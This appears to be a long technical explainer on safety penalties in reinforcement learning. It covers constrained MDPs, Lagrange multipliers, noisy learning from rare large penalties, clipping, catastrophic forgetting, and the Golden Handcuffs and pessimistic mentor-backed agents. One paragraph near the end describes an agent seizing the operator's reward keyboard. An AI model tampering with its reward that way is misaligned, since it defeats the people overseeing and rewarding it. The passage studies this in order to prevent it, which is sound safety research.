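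This rule gives safety the strict priority that a designer might want from an infinite penalty, but it also accepts any delay for a slightly lower risk. If the robot's long path has a 4.99% risk and its short path has a 5% risk, the rule selects the long path even if that path takes a thousand steps. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* describes the choice between this strict priority and a finite penalty as unsatisfactory because neither lets an operator directly control the balance between safety and efficiency.

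A finite penalty trades reward against the risk of failure, but the designer can't tell how much risk will be optimal without solving the problem. According to *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024), the relationship between a dead-end penalty and the resulting failure probability is unclear. In the robot's original problem, the chance of a fall drops directly from 5% to 0 at a penalty of 28, so no penalty makes a 2% chance the only optimal outcome.

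### Constraints and adjustable penalties

A constrained Markov decision process states the limit directly. The agent has to maximise its return subject to a limit η on some other discounted total, such as the discounted failure probability:

maximise V, subject to N ≤ η.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot accepts a 2% chance of a fall per trip. Falls happen one step after the start, so at γ = 0.9 the limit on N is 0.018. Always taking the short path gives N = 0.045, which exceeds the limit. Always taking the long path meets the limit, with a value of 7.29. The best solution is to take the short path on a random 40% of trips. The chance of a fall is then 0.4 × 5% = 2%, and the value is 0.4 × 8.55 + 0.6 × 7.29 = 7.79.

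The usual way to connect this problem with penalties is a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on each unit of discounted risk. The agent maximises

V − λ(N − η).

For a fixed λ, the term λη is the same for every policy, so this is the ordinary penalised problem with P = λ. But an algorithm can adjust λ, raising it when the current policy's risk is above the limit and lowering it, though never below 0, when the risk is below the limit.

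Suppose λ starts at 0 and the algorithm adds 100 × (N − 0.018) after each round, in which the robot adopts the best policy for the current λ. The robot takes the short path at first, and λ rises by 2.7 per round. After 11 rounds λ is 29.7, which is above the switching point of 28, so the robot moves to the long path and λ starts to fall by 1.8 per round. From then on the process repeats every five rounds:

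| λ | Best path | Risk of a fall | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.7 | Long | 0% | −1.8 |
| 27.9 | Short | 5% | +2.7 |
| 30.6 | Long | 0% | −1.8 |
| 28.8 | Long | 0% | −1.8 |
| 27.0 | Short | 5% | +2.7 |

The robot takes the short path in two rounds out of five, so the risk averages exactly 2% over the cycle, although no single round has that risk. If the designer stops the process and keeps the latest policy, the robot either breaks the limit on every trip or gives up all the reward that the limit would have allowed.

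On the edge between two policies, the final multiplier is also the extra return the agent could earn per unit of additional risk. For the robot, raising the limit on N from 0.018 to 0.019 would raise the best value by 0.028. In the earlier problem with a short path, a middle path and a detour, the multiplier is 5.83 for any limit on N between 0 and 0.285, and 1.19 for any between 0.285 and 0.95. Very different limits can therefore have the same multiplier, so a designer can't recover the limit from the penalty.

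### Why the right penalty doesn't select the right policy

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier example, in which γ is 0.1 and an agent can either stay safe or take a reward of 1 and fail one step later. The designer limits the discounted failure probability to 0.01. If the agent takes the reward with probability θ, its discounted failure probability is 0.1θ, so the best permitted choice is θ = 0.1.

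At the switching point, where the penalty is 10, every θ has a value of 0. No other penalty makes θ = 0.1 optimal. But an algorithm that solves the penalised problem could also return θ = 0, which uses none of the permitted risk, or θ = 1, which is ten times the limit.

This is consistent with strong duality, a standard result for constrained decision processes. It guarantees that at the right multiplier, the best penalised value plus λη equals the best value under the constraint. Here, 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is the ordinary return at θ = 0.1. For the robot, 7.29 + 28 × 0.018 = 7.79. Duality also guarantees that at least one optimal policy of the penalised problem solves the constrained one, but not that all of them do. Massiani and colleagues note that multiplier-based learning methods typically assume that the policies they find meet the constraint.

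When the limit is zero, by contrast, the agent can meet it by never taking an action that could lead to failure. The constraint then amounts to removing those actions, which leaves an ordinary decision process with a deterministic optimal policy. In the example, every penalty above 10 gives the right answer in this case.

The solution θ = 0.1 also depends on the agent deciding only once, at the start. If it chooses again on every step, the probability has to be 1/11, because an agent that stays safe now may still take the reward later. The policy has to be random only if it can't depend on time. An agent that can count steps can wait for one step and then take the reward, so the failure comes two steps from the start and has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01. All three policies have a return of 0.1 and meet the limit exactly.

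Their real failure probabilities are very different, however, because the agent that decides once fails in 10% of runs and the other two always fail eventually. A 1% limit on the discounted probability therefore permits certain failure. The low γ makes this example extreme, but even at γ = 0.99, a certain failure after 459 steps has a discounted weight of just under 1%. To limit the ordinary probability, the designer has to count failures without discounting them. A matching penalty would have to grow over time, reaching λ/γᵗ at step t.

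### What constraints offer and what they cost

A constraint solves the problem of ties, because the limit itself excludes the policies that are too risky. A 2% limit also allows the same risk when the rewards change, while a fixed penalty can stop working. If the robot's reward for a delivery doubles to 20, the switching penalty doubles to 56, and a fixed penalty of 30 no longer keeps the robot off the ledge.

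For a small problem with known probabilities, the designer can find the exact solution by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are discounted visit counts, one for each pair of a state and an action. The return is the sum of each count times its reward, and the risk is another weighted sum of the counts. Further equations keep the visits to each state consistent with the visits to the states before it. In the robot's solution, the counts at the start are 0.4 for the short path and 0.6 for the long one, which are also the probabilities of the two actions.

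This is difficult for large tasks, since a task with a million states and ten actions per state has ten million unknowns. According to *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), methods with strict guarantees still rely on linear programming, which scales poorly. The paper instead develops a shield that keeps the agent safe throughout training but requires the designer to know the probabilities that govern safety.

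A constraint can also be impossible to meet. If the robot's long path has a 4% risk, no policy can meet a 2% limit, so the multiplier rises forever. Once it passes 172, the robot takes the safer path, so the method acts like a very large penalty.

When a limit on the probability of failure applies to the average over all starting states, the agent can meet it while taking more risk from the states where risk brings the most reward. With two equally likely starting states and a limit of 2%, it could fail in 4% of the runs from one and in none from the other. The best policy then depends on how often runs begin in each state. Massiani and colleagues point out that this dependence disappears when the limit is zero.

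The designer still has to choose the limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that earlier work usually set it far too high, for example at a total cost of 25, when it should have aimed to minimise the chance of failure. Penalties can also work better in practice than their weaker theory suggests. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which penalty methods found useful policies that met the constraints and outperformed constrained methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization, which builds the limit into each policy update.

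## What does the size of a penalty do to learning?

An agent that solves its problem exactly behaves the same way with any penalty above the threshold. The agents in benchmarks learn by trial and error, so they have to estimate a penalty's effect from a limited number of accidents, usually with a neural network, while deciding which actions to try next. For these agents, penalties of 30 and 10,000 can lead to very different behaviour even when both are above the threshold.

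### Rare penalties and noisy returns

Suppose each run has a 0.001 chance of an accident, with a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is 1 per run, but almost all runs receive no penalty and about one in a thousand receives 1,000. A penalty P with probability q has a variance of q(1−q)P², which is 999 here, so the standard deviation is 31.6.

The expected penalty per run is 1 in every row of the table. The fourth column gives how many runs it takes for the average penalty to have a standard error of 0.1.

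| Chance of an accident | Penalty | Standard deviation per run | Runs needed | Chance of no accident in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 900 | Almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.95 | 9,900 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 99,900 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 | 999,900 | 90% |

In the third row, more than a third of agents would have no accidents in 1,000 runs, and so no evidence of any danger. An agent that had three would estimate the expected penalty at three times its true value.

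If the chance of an accident stays the same, raising the penalty makes differences in ordinary rewards harder to detect, because the returns become noisier. It doesn't make the expected penalty harder to estimate in relative terms, since the noise and the expected penalty grow in proportion. Suppose two policies both have a 0.001 chance of an accident, and one earns 1 more in ordinary rewards. To compare their average returns with a standard error of half that difference, the agent needs about 80 runs of each policy at a penalty of 100, 8,000 at a penalty of 1,000 and 800,000 at a penalty of 10,000. The number of runs grows with the square of the penalty, even though the penalty doesn't affect which policy is better.

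### One accident in a batch

A neural network trained to reduce squared errors changes its weights in proportion to the size of each error. Thomas and colleagues train their network on batches of 256 experiences. If one experience is an accident with an error of 1,000 and the other 255 each have an error of 1, the accident affects the update about four times as much as the others combined, even if they all push the weights in the same direction. Because the network uses the same weights for every state, the correction can also lower its estimates for safe states that resemble the dangerous one.

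The effect of a large penalty can outlast the batch that contains it. Thomas and colleagues use Adam, a common training method that divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. With Adam's usual settings, a single gradient 1,000 times the normal size leaves later steps about 30 times smaller than normal once its direct effect has faded. That factor of 30 takes roughly another 1,400 updates to halve, and in the meantime the network learns little from ordinary rewards.

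Some programs limit the size of the update instead of the size of the penalty. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a code library for safe reinforcement learning, gives an example. The program estimates two advantages for each action: how much more reward it brings than the policy's average, and how much more cost. It then combines them as

(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage)/(1 + λ),

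where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If both advantages lie between −1 and 1, so does the result, however large λ is. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which action looks best, but it shrinks the reward's share of the update. At λ = 99, a reward advantage of 1 counts only as much as a cost advantage of 0.01, so a small error in the cost estimate can hide it.

### Early accidents and exploration

So far, the delivery robot's chance of falling has been a fixed property of the ledge. If crossing takes skill, that chance depends on what the robot has learned. Suppose a beginner falls on 10% of crossings and a practised robot on 0.1%. At γ = 0.9, the ledge is then worth 8.1 − 0.09P to the beginner and about 8.99 − 0.0009P to the practised robot. The long path is safe and worth 7.29 to both.

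The long path is better for the beginner if the penalty is above 9, but for the practised robot only if the penalty is above 1,890. For penalties between 9 and 1,890, the best policy is to cross the ledge skilfully, but a robot that follows its current estimates takes the long path and never gets the practice it needs.

Bad luck can have the same effect on a robot that is already skilled. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 1,000, a single fall lowers a table-based estimate by about 100, although the expected penalty per crossing is only about 1. After 44 safe crossings, the remaining error would be about 1, but a robot that now avoids the ledge makes no crossings. An agent corrects an estimate that is too high by trying the action, but it avoids an action whose estimate is too low, so that error can last until random exploration happens to correct it.

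This caution may be useful when accidents during training cause real damage. In a simulator, where accidents do little harm, it can make sense to delay the caution until after training. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes a robot navigation method that does this. The method keeps the penalty for a violation fixed during training, partly to encourage exploration, even though this leads to some violations. At test time, the program adjusts the penalty for each decision, and the robot commits fewer violations than it did in training.

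### When clipping erases the penalty

Large rewards cause the same numerical problems as large penalties, so designers sometimes clip both. DQN, the neural network version of Q-learning that DeepMind trained on Atari games, clipped every reward to the range −1 to 1 so that the same settings could work for every game.

Clipping would turn the delivery robot's reward of 10 into 1, and any penalty of at least 1 into 1. The short path would then be worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the long path 0.729, so the robot would stay on the ledge whether the designer had chosen a penalty of 30 or 30,000. Without clipping, any penalty above 28 would make it take the long path. Dividing every reward and penalty by the same constant avoids this problem because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Another solution is to clip only the ordinary rewards and then subtract the penalty.

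DQN also clips the error used in each update to between −1 and 1, which can stop a penalty's size from affecting the agent's estimate even if the rewards aren't clipped. The accident with probability 0.001 and penalty 1,000 has an expected penalty of 1. If the agent's current estimate of the expected penalty is x, the estimate moves towards 0 in proportion to x on the 999 runs in 1,000 without an accident. On the remaining run, the error is nearly 1,000, but DQN clips it to 1. These movements balance when 0.999x = 0.001, so the estimate settles near 0.001 instead of 1. A penalty of 10 would produce the same estimate.

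If an action always brings the penalty, clipping the error slows learning but doesn't change the final estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and errors clipped to between -1 and 1, each update moves a table-based estimate by at most 0.1, so the estimate takes about 10,000 updates to fall by 1,000.

A logarithm compresses large numbers without making them all equal. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replace each reward or cost z that their network reads with

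sign(z) × log(1 + |z|).

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. The compression is harmless in their method because the network uses these numbers only as inputs and learns by imitating a teacher's actions. An agent that maximised the compressed rewards would be solving a different problem. For the delivery robot, the penalty at which the best path changes would rise from 28 to about 823.

### Forgetting accidents that no longer happen

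An agent that learns to avoid an accident stops collecting evidence about it. This does no harm if the agent stores its estimates in a table, because each estimate stays the same until the agent tries that action again. But a neural network can forget what it learned about the accident. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that DQN agents repeatedly returned to catastrophic states for as long as they continued to learn, even in very simple problems.

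DQN learns from a replay memory, a store of recent experiences from which it draws random batches. Suppose the memory holds the last 100,000 steps and contains one accident. With batches of 32, the accident appears in about one update in 3,000, and it drops out of the memory 100,000 steps after it happened. From then on, no update keeps the estimate for the dangerous action low. Updates for safe states with similar features can gradually raise it until the agent chooses that action again. The agent then has another accident, and the cycle repeats.

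A larger penalty may only lengthen the time between accidents. Suppose the network's estimate of the penalty shrinks by 1% every 1,000 steps, and the agent returns to the dangerous action once the estimate falls below 10. With a penalty of 100, this takes 229,000 steps. A penalty of 1,000 only doubles that to 458,000.

Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear. As Nangue Tasse and colleagues summarise it, the agent trains a separate model to predict the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It then multiplies that probability by a constant and subtracts the result from its Q-learning targets. The agent therefore receives a penalty for approaching danger as well as for the accident.

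The method of Thomas and colleagues can also keep reminding the agent of the danger, though they designed it to prevent accidents, not forgetting. Their agent practises on short runs simulated by its learned model of the world, which supply 90% of the experiences in each batch. Since the designer has specified which states are failures, a simulated crash can teach the agent the same thing as a real one. This works only if the model is accurate near the danger and the simulated runs still go there.

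### Sweeping the penalty on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A run ended if the robot fell or, in the cheetah's case, touched the ground with its head. They removed the usual survival bonus for the hopper, ant and humanoid because it would have acted as a hidden safety penalty.

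The program updates the penalty after each run, as the observed range of rewards widens. At γ = 0.99 and with a horizon of 10 steps, the one-off penalty rises from 10.6 to 163 if the range widens from [0, 1] to [−1, 5]. The program looks up the current penalty whenever it computes a target, instead of storing the penalty with each experience, so a new penalty immediately applies to old accidents too.

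They trained each method five times per robot and compared returns with the total number of violations during training. Their agent earned similar or higher returns than four established safe learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. But those methods didn't learn a model of the world, so the difference can't be attributed to the penalty alone. A more informative comparison is with the same algorithm at a penalty of 0, which learned about as quickly but had more violations, even though it still lost all later reward after a fall.

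The four established methods needed more tuning. Three of them had a safety weight, which the researchers picked from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For one Lagrangian method, they chose 1,000 for the hopper and cheetah but 1 for the ant and humanoid, so a weight that works for one robot may not work for another.

Thomas and colleagues also fixed the penalty by hand at several sizes. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent's rewards rose more slowly. An exact solution would show no such trade-off above the threshold. One reason it appears here is that the agent chooses partly at random, and a larger penalty makes dangerous choices less likely. Another is that the agent averages over several models. If one model in five predicts a crash, the action's estimated value falls by a fifth of the penalty, discounted for any delay. With a larger penalty, a smaller share of the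 models predicting a crash is therefore enough to steer the agent away from an action, even if those predictions are wrong.

### Lava and living patterns

In the 2023 experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an agent started next to a square of lava and had to walk around a wall to a goal. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. A quarter of the time, a random action replaced the one it chose. The researchers varied the penalty for entering the lava from 0 to 5. They used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and a 10% rate of random exploration, and averaged the results over 70 training runs of 10,000 episodes each.

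Agents trained with small penalties ended their episodes early in the lava, and those trained with large penalties took longer to learn. Part of this delay may come from taking a longer, safer route to the goal rather than from slower learning, because the researchers measured time in steps. The largest penalty tested was five times the goal reward, so the results don't show what happens when penalties are hundreds of times larger than the ordinary rewards.

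Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a sharper failure in a sweep on SafeLife, a set of grid tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The penalty is a coefficient λ times the side effects of the agent's actions, such as damage to patterns it should have left alone.

In the pattern-removal task, the exact size of λ made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, the agents' performance dropped quickly, and soon they gave up all reward to avoid side effects. This resembles a switching point between two policies, except that just above 0.35, performance had already fallen but safety had not yet improved. An agent trained with a smaller penalty earned more reward and was no less safe, so in terms of these totals the agents in between were worse than a policy that was available to them. Apart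 from differences due to discounting, raising the penalty can't have this result when the problem is solved exactly, so the learning process itself must have failed.

The pattern-creation task had a more gradual trade-off, but no setting worked well. The score gave 75 points for full reward and up to 25 for speed, and subtracted 200 per unit of side effects. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. The researchers had set γ at 0.97 for this task because agents often accidentally destroyed patterns they had just made, and a lower γ kept creation worthwhile by weakening the penalty for the later loss. For example, if creating a pattern gives a reward of 1 and losing it 50 steps later gives −1, the net value is 0.78 at γ = 0.97 but only 0.05 at γ = 0.999.

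In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit, and the researchers varied λ and γ together. They expected a higher γ to help agents reach distant exits, but it had only a weak effect on the score. The penalty mattered more, and larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the damage stayed substantial at every setting. The levels contained fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones that soon recovered when disturbed, and no agent reliably learned to walk through the yellow region. An agent that hasn't learned to tell the two patterns apart can't choose the safer route, however large the penalty.

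### Using the range of values as the penalty

A designer can avoid choosing a number by letting the agent derive the penalty from its own value estimates. The 2023 algorithm of Nangue Tasse and colleagues starts with all its records at 0 and repeats four steps:

1. Record the smallest and largest ordinary rewards seen so far.
2. Record the lowest and highest values seen so far, counting both these rewards and the agent's estimate for the current state.
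3. Set the penalty to the highest recorded value minus the lowest.
4. If the agent has just entered a failure state, replace its reward with minus the penalty, then update the policy and the value estimates as usual.

The penalty is based on the principle that an agent should never gain more by failing than the difference between the highest and lowest values it estimates are possible. In the lava grid, this penalty balanced failures and learning time well. It also grew as the agent's actions became less reliable.

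That growth comes from a feedback loop. The penalty lowers the estimated values of states near a failure, which can lower the lowest recorded value, which raises the penalty. Suppose the highest value is M, and let w be the discounted visit count from the most dangerous state. If that state brings no ordinary reward, its value is −wP. Once the estimates have caught up with the current penalty, the next one is

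new penalty = M + w × old penalty.

If w is below 1, the penalty settles at M/(1−w). The table starts with a penalty of 1 and M = 1. In each round, the estimates adjust fully to the current penalty.

| Discounted visit count w | Penalty after 10 rounds | Penalty after 100 rounds | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 171 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | No limit |

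A count of 1 is not unusual, since it occurs whenever the agent can reach a state from which failure on the next step is certain. With a learning rate of 0.1, each accident from the worst such state lowers that state's estimate by 0.1M and raises the penalty by the same amount, so the penalty grows in proportion to the number of accidents. Exponential growth requires a count above 1, which is possible only if the agent carries on after failing. Nangue Tasse and colleagues restrict their method to failures that end the run, which rules out this growth.

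They acknowledge that the penalty slowly increases with each accident in an uncertain world. Some increase is useful because, as the previous section showed, policies with similar risks can require a penalty much larger than the range of ordinary values. But the loop doesn't measure the difference in risk between policies. If the agent must choose between a 50% and a 51% chance of immediate failure in the most dangerous state, the penalty settles at about 2M, while the worst case requires 100M.

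The records also never shrink, so if a network briefly overestimates a value, the penalty stays high after the estimate has recovered. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw temporary estimates above a million in Atari games, and one such estimate would keep the penalty above a million for the rest of training. Estimating ordinary values in a separate network trained without the penalty would break the feedback loop. Clipping those estimates to the limits set by the ordinary rewards would keep temporary errors out of the records.

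The 2026 version by Nangue Tasse and colleagues keeps the same basic rule, works with any learning algorithm, and adds no settings to tune. They report that it lets agents learn safe policies in complex simulated control tasks.

### Learned penalties against constraints

The main test of the 2023 algorithm used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot earned rewards for moving towards a goal and reaching it, after which the goal moved elsewhere. Touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared four agents, training each ten times with at most 1,000 steps per episode. One used TRPO, a standard method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Another used TRPO with the learned penalty. The other two, Constrained Policy Optimization and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, used constraints.

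The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. The other three agents earned higher returns but collided much more often. Unlike the first agent, the one with the learned penalty sometimes went around a hazard even when this meant giving up the rewards for approaching the goal. In a second task with one large hazard, it performed about equally well whether random actions replaced 0%, 25% or 50% of its own.

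This comparison doesn't show that adapting the penalty is better than choosing a good fixed one, because the only fixed penalty tested was 1, which may have been too small. A comparison with an agent whose penalty was fixed at 10 or 100 would have been more useful.

The constrained agents also had a difficult target, since the researchers set their cost limit to 0. They report that 0 was the best limit they found, but *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* found that Lagrangian methods did much worse in Safety Gym at a limit of 0 than at the usual 25. At 0, training became unstable and the agents couldn't earn a reasonable reward.

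One possible reason is the standard multiplier update. Costs are never negative, so with a limit of 0 the multiplier is another penalty that can rise but never fall. The agent's mistakes early in training drive it up, and it stays up after the agent has become skilled.

### Adjusting the penalty during and after training

With a limit above 0, the multiplier can fall again, but the designer still has to choose its starting value and how fast it changes. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another code library, agents may earn little reward if either is too large and may break the constraint if either is too small. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) tested the multiplier's learning rate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a task with several agents, and the results differed greatly. A Lagrangian method thus replaces the choice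 of a penalty with other choices that can matter just as much.

The multiplier can also swing back and forth, as it did for the delivery robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020. The ordinary update responds only to accumulated violations, so it reacts late. Their version adds one term for the size of the current violation and another for how quickly the cost is changing. This reduces overshooting, though it can't stop the robot from switching between paths.

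Another option is to apply the penalty after training, when it can no longer disturb the value estimates. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues do this with a network that learns new tasks from its recent history without changing its weights. During training, the network learns to imitate a teacher and to predict the immediate cost of each action. During use, the program multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

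The program starts the multiplier λ at 0 and adjusts it in the usual way after each episode, within a fixed range. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, the costly one's probability falls from 50% to 27% at λ = 1 and to 0.7% at λ = 5. For a given history, raising λ provably never increases the expected predicted cost. The expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across the policy's actions, so λ has no effect if all the available actions have the same predicted cost.

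Compared with the same kind of network without the multiplier, this method had a lower average cost in all five simulated tasks and a lower average return in four. Two of the tasks involved robots running under a hidden speed limit. But the method predicts costs only one step ahead. If a car is speeding towards a pedestrian who is still ten steps away, braking and accelerating both have an immediate cost of 0, so no multiplier, however large, makes the program more likely to brake.

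## Can a large penalty that is never paid make an agent cautious?

An agent that learns from penalties has to receive some first, and large, rare penalties make its estimates noisy. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed an agent that never receives a penalty but starts by believing that a very large one is possible. They call the design Golden Handcuffs, a phrase for pay too good to give up.

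### A penalty that exists only in the agent's beliefs

The true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent's beliefs also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent has one or more trusted mentors, such as a person or a program known to be safe.

On each step, the agent calculates the optimal value by averaging over all the worlds it considers possible, weighted by their probability. Values in this section are normalised to lie between −L and 1. If the optimal value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but it occasionally explores by letting a randomly chosen mentor take over for a while. True values are never below 0, so only the imagined penalty can bring the estimate down to −1.

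The agent becomes cautious well before a mentor has to step in. Suppose its present routine earns 0.8 per step. An untried scheme might earn 1 per step, but with probability q it leads to −L forever. The scheme is worth

(1−q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − (L+1)q.

At L = 999, this is below 0.8 if q is above 0.0002, so the agent keeps to its routine. If the routine earned 0.99 per step, any q above 0.00001 would deter it. With L = 0, the agent earning 0.8 would accept up to a 20% chance of never earning anything again.

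### Why experience doesn't rule the penalty out

The agent continues to treat a penalty as possible even if it never comes. Its initial beliefs cover every world that a computer program can simulate, with less weight on worlds that need longer programs. For any event E that a program can detect, one of these worlds behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives −L on every step. Until E happens, the two worlds make the same predictions, so new evidence changes their weights by the same factor. If the penalising world starts with a thousandth of the true world's weight, that ratio is the same after a million steps without E.

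*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) contains a precursor of this construction. Its imagined world gives a reward of 0, the lowest the agent considers possible, forever after E. Such a small, improbable loss would barely affect an agent that averaged over worlds, so this agent considers the worst case instead. It lists the most probable worlds until they cover a share β of its total belief, then picks the policy whose lowest value across those worlds is highest. If the list includes the world that penalises E, any policy that causes E on the next step has a worst-case value of 0. If every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the mentor acts. The agent also asks the mentor to act at other times, and is more likely to do so when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the worst-case value.

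Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1−β)/(cw),

where w is the initial weight of the true world and c is the weight of the penalising world relative to it. If c is 0.001 and w is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. At β = 0.95, the formula gives no guarantee at all. A period in which the mentor chooses every action can help, because it raises the true world's weight before the agent starts to act.

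They also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help approaches 0, but they don't say how quickly. The agent doesn't simply copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails with a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

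One hope is that an agent that judges actions by their worst case won't tamper with its own reward. Suppose an operator types the rewards on a keyboard. The agent may consider two worlds possible, one in which the reward is whatever number someone types and one in which it is the operator's satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard is worth a lot in the first world and little in the second. The agent counts only the lower value, so it leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal argument that needs more rigour.

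In an earlier paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used much the same construction to expose a defect in AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with beliefs about all computable worlds. They chose its initial beliefs so that it was almost certain of receiving 0 forever if it departed from some fixed policy. Following the policy never tests this belief, so AIXI keeps following even a poor policy as long as its rewards stay far enough above 0. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, such an agent explores only when its expected future payoff falls below a preset level. For example, if it is 99% sure that departing leads to 0 forever, departing is worth at most 0.01, so it will stick to any policy worth more than that.

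An imagined penalty makes an agent stick to what it already does, whether that is good or bad. Golden Handcuffs needs mentors partly for this reason, because they can show the agent something better when they take control.

### How likely must the penalty be before a mentor takes over?

Suppose the agent believes that, whatever it does, it will receive −L on every step from now on with probability q. Otherwise it earns at most 1 per step. Its value then has a ceiling:

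V ≤ 1 − (L+1)q.

The ceiling reaches −1 when q = 2/(L+1), so any probability at least that high guarantees a hand-over. At L = 999, this threshold is 0.002. Cohen and Hutter's β sets a similar threshold, because their agent's list always includes any world with a probability above 1−β. A β of 0.95 gives a threshold of 5%, the same as L = 39.

A penalty that stops after n steps has less effect because those steps account for only 1−γⁿ of the total weight, so q must be at least 2/[(L+1)(1−γⁿ)].

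| How long the reward of −L lasts | Probability that guarantees a hand-over (L = 999, γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.2 |
| 10 steps | 0.021 |
| 100 steps | 0.0032 |
| Forever | 0.002 |

To trigger a hand-over, a single immediate penalty of −L must be a hundred times as probable as a permanent one, because one step carries only 1% of the weight. If L is below 199 and every other reward is 1, even a single penalty that is sure to occur won't trigger a hand-over. Delay also weakens a permanent penalty, so if it begins 500 steps from now, the agent has to consider it about 30% likely before handing over.

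### Why hand-overs for safety are limited

The value is also at least −L times the average probability that a future reward is negative, where the average uses the normalised discount weights, because no reward is below −L. The value therefore stays above −1 if this average is below 1/L, or about 0.001 at L = 999. For a permanent penalty with a probability between 0.001 and 0.002, the hand-over depends on what the agent expects to earn otherwise.

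The agent therefore hands over control for safety only when it gives negative rewards an average probability of at least 1/L. Negative rewards never come, so these predictions are mistakes. The agent can make only a limited number of them, because each one shifts its belief towards worlds where negative rewards are less likely.

The limit is easiest to derive when the true world involves no chance. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the agent gives, just before each reward, to its being negative. Each reward turns out not to be negative, so the agent gave what it observed a probability of at most 1−p₁, then 1−p₂, and so on. The true world had initial weight w and predicted every observation with certainty, so the product of these probabilities can't fall below w:

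(1−p₁)(1−p₂)(1−p₃)… ≥ w.

Because −ln(1−p) is at least p, taking logarithms gives p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … ≤ ln(1/w). If w is one in a million, the false alarms about the next reward add up to at most about 13.8, however long the agent runs. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the same limit holds on average when the environment is random.

The agent also makes forecasts further ahead, and it can repeat a false alarm about one reward on each of the s steps before it. For forecasts s steps ahead, the limit is therefore s × ln(1/w). Averaging over s with the discount weights gives a total of ln(1/w)/(1−γ). Each hand-over uses up at least 1/L of this total, so the expected number of steps on which a mentor takes over for safety is at most

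L/(1−γ) × ln(1/w).

With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = one in a million, this is about 1.4 million steps over an endless run. With γ = 0.999, it is ten times as many. The argument would fail without discounting. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that an agent's confidence that no future reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function, but its confidence about the near future grows much sooner.

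Separately, the agent hands control to mentors for exploration. When no mentor is exploring, the agent starts an exploration at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and it lasts ln t/[6(1−γ)] steps. At γ = 0.99, this probability is 1% after a million steps, but each exploration then lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are still in control about 70% of the time. Their share falls to 26% after a billion steps and 4% after a trillion.

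### Performance and safety

In their performance theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. The comparison on each step starts from the agent's current situation, so if the agent has already ruined its prospects, the mentor inherits the same poor prospects and the agent doesn't appear to be behind.

With one mentor and the numbers above, the guarantee becomes informative only after about 2 × 10²³ steps, when the upper bound on the agent's average squared shortfall drops below 1, the largest shortfall possible. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

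The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognise. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that checks whether E has happened. There is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K+C),

the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has caused it. Nobody has to write the program or even know what E is, but L has to double with every extra bit.

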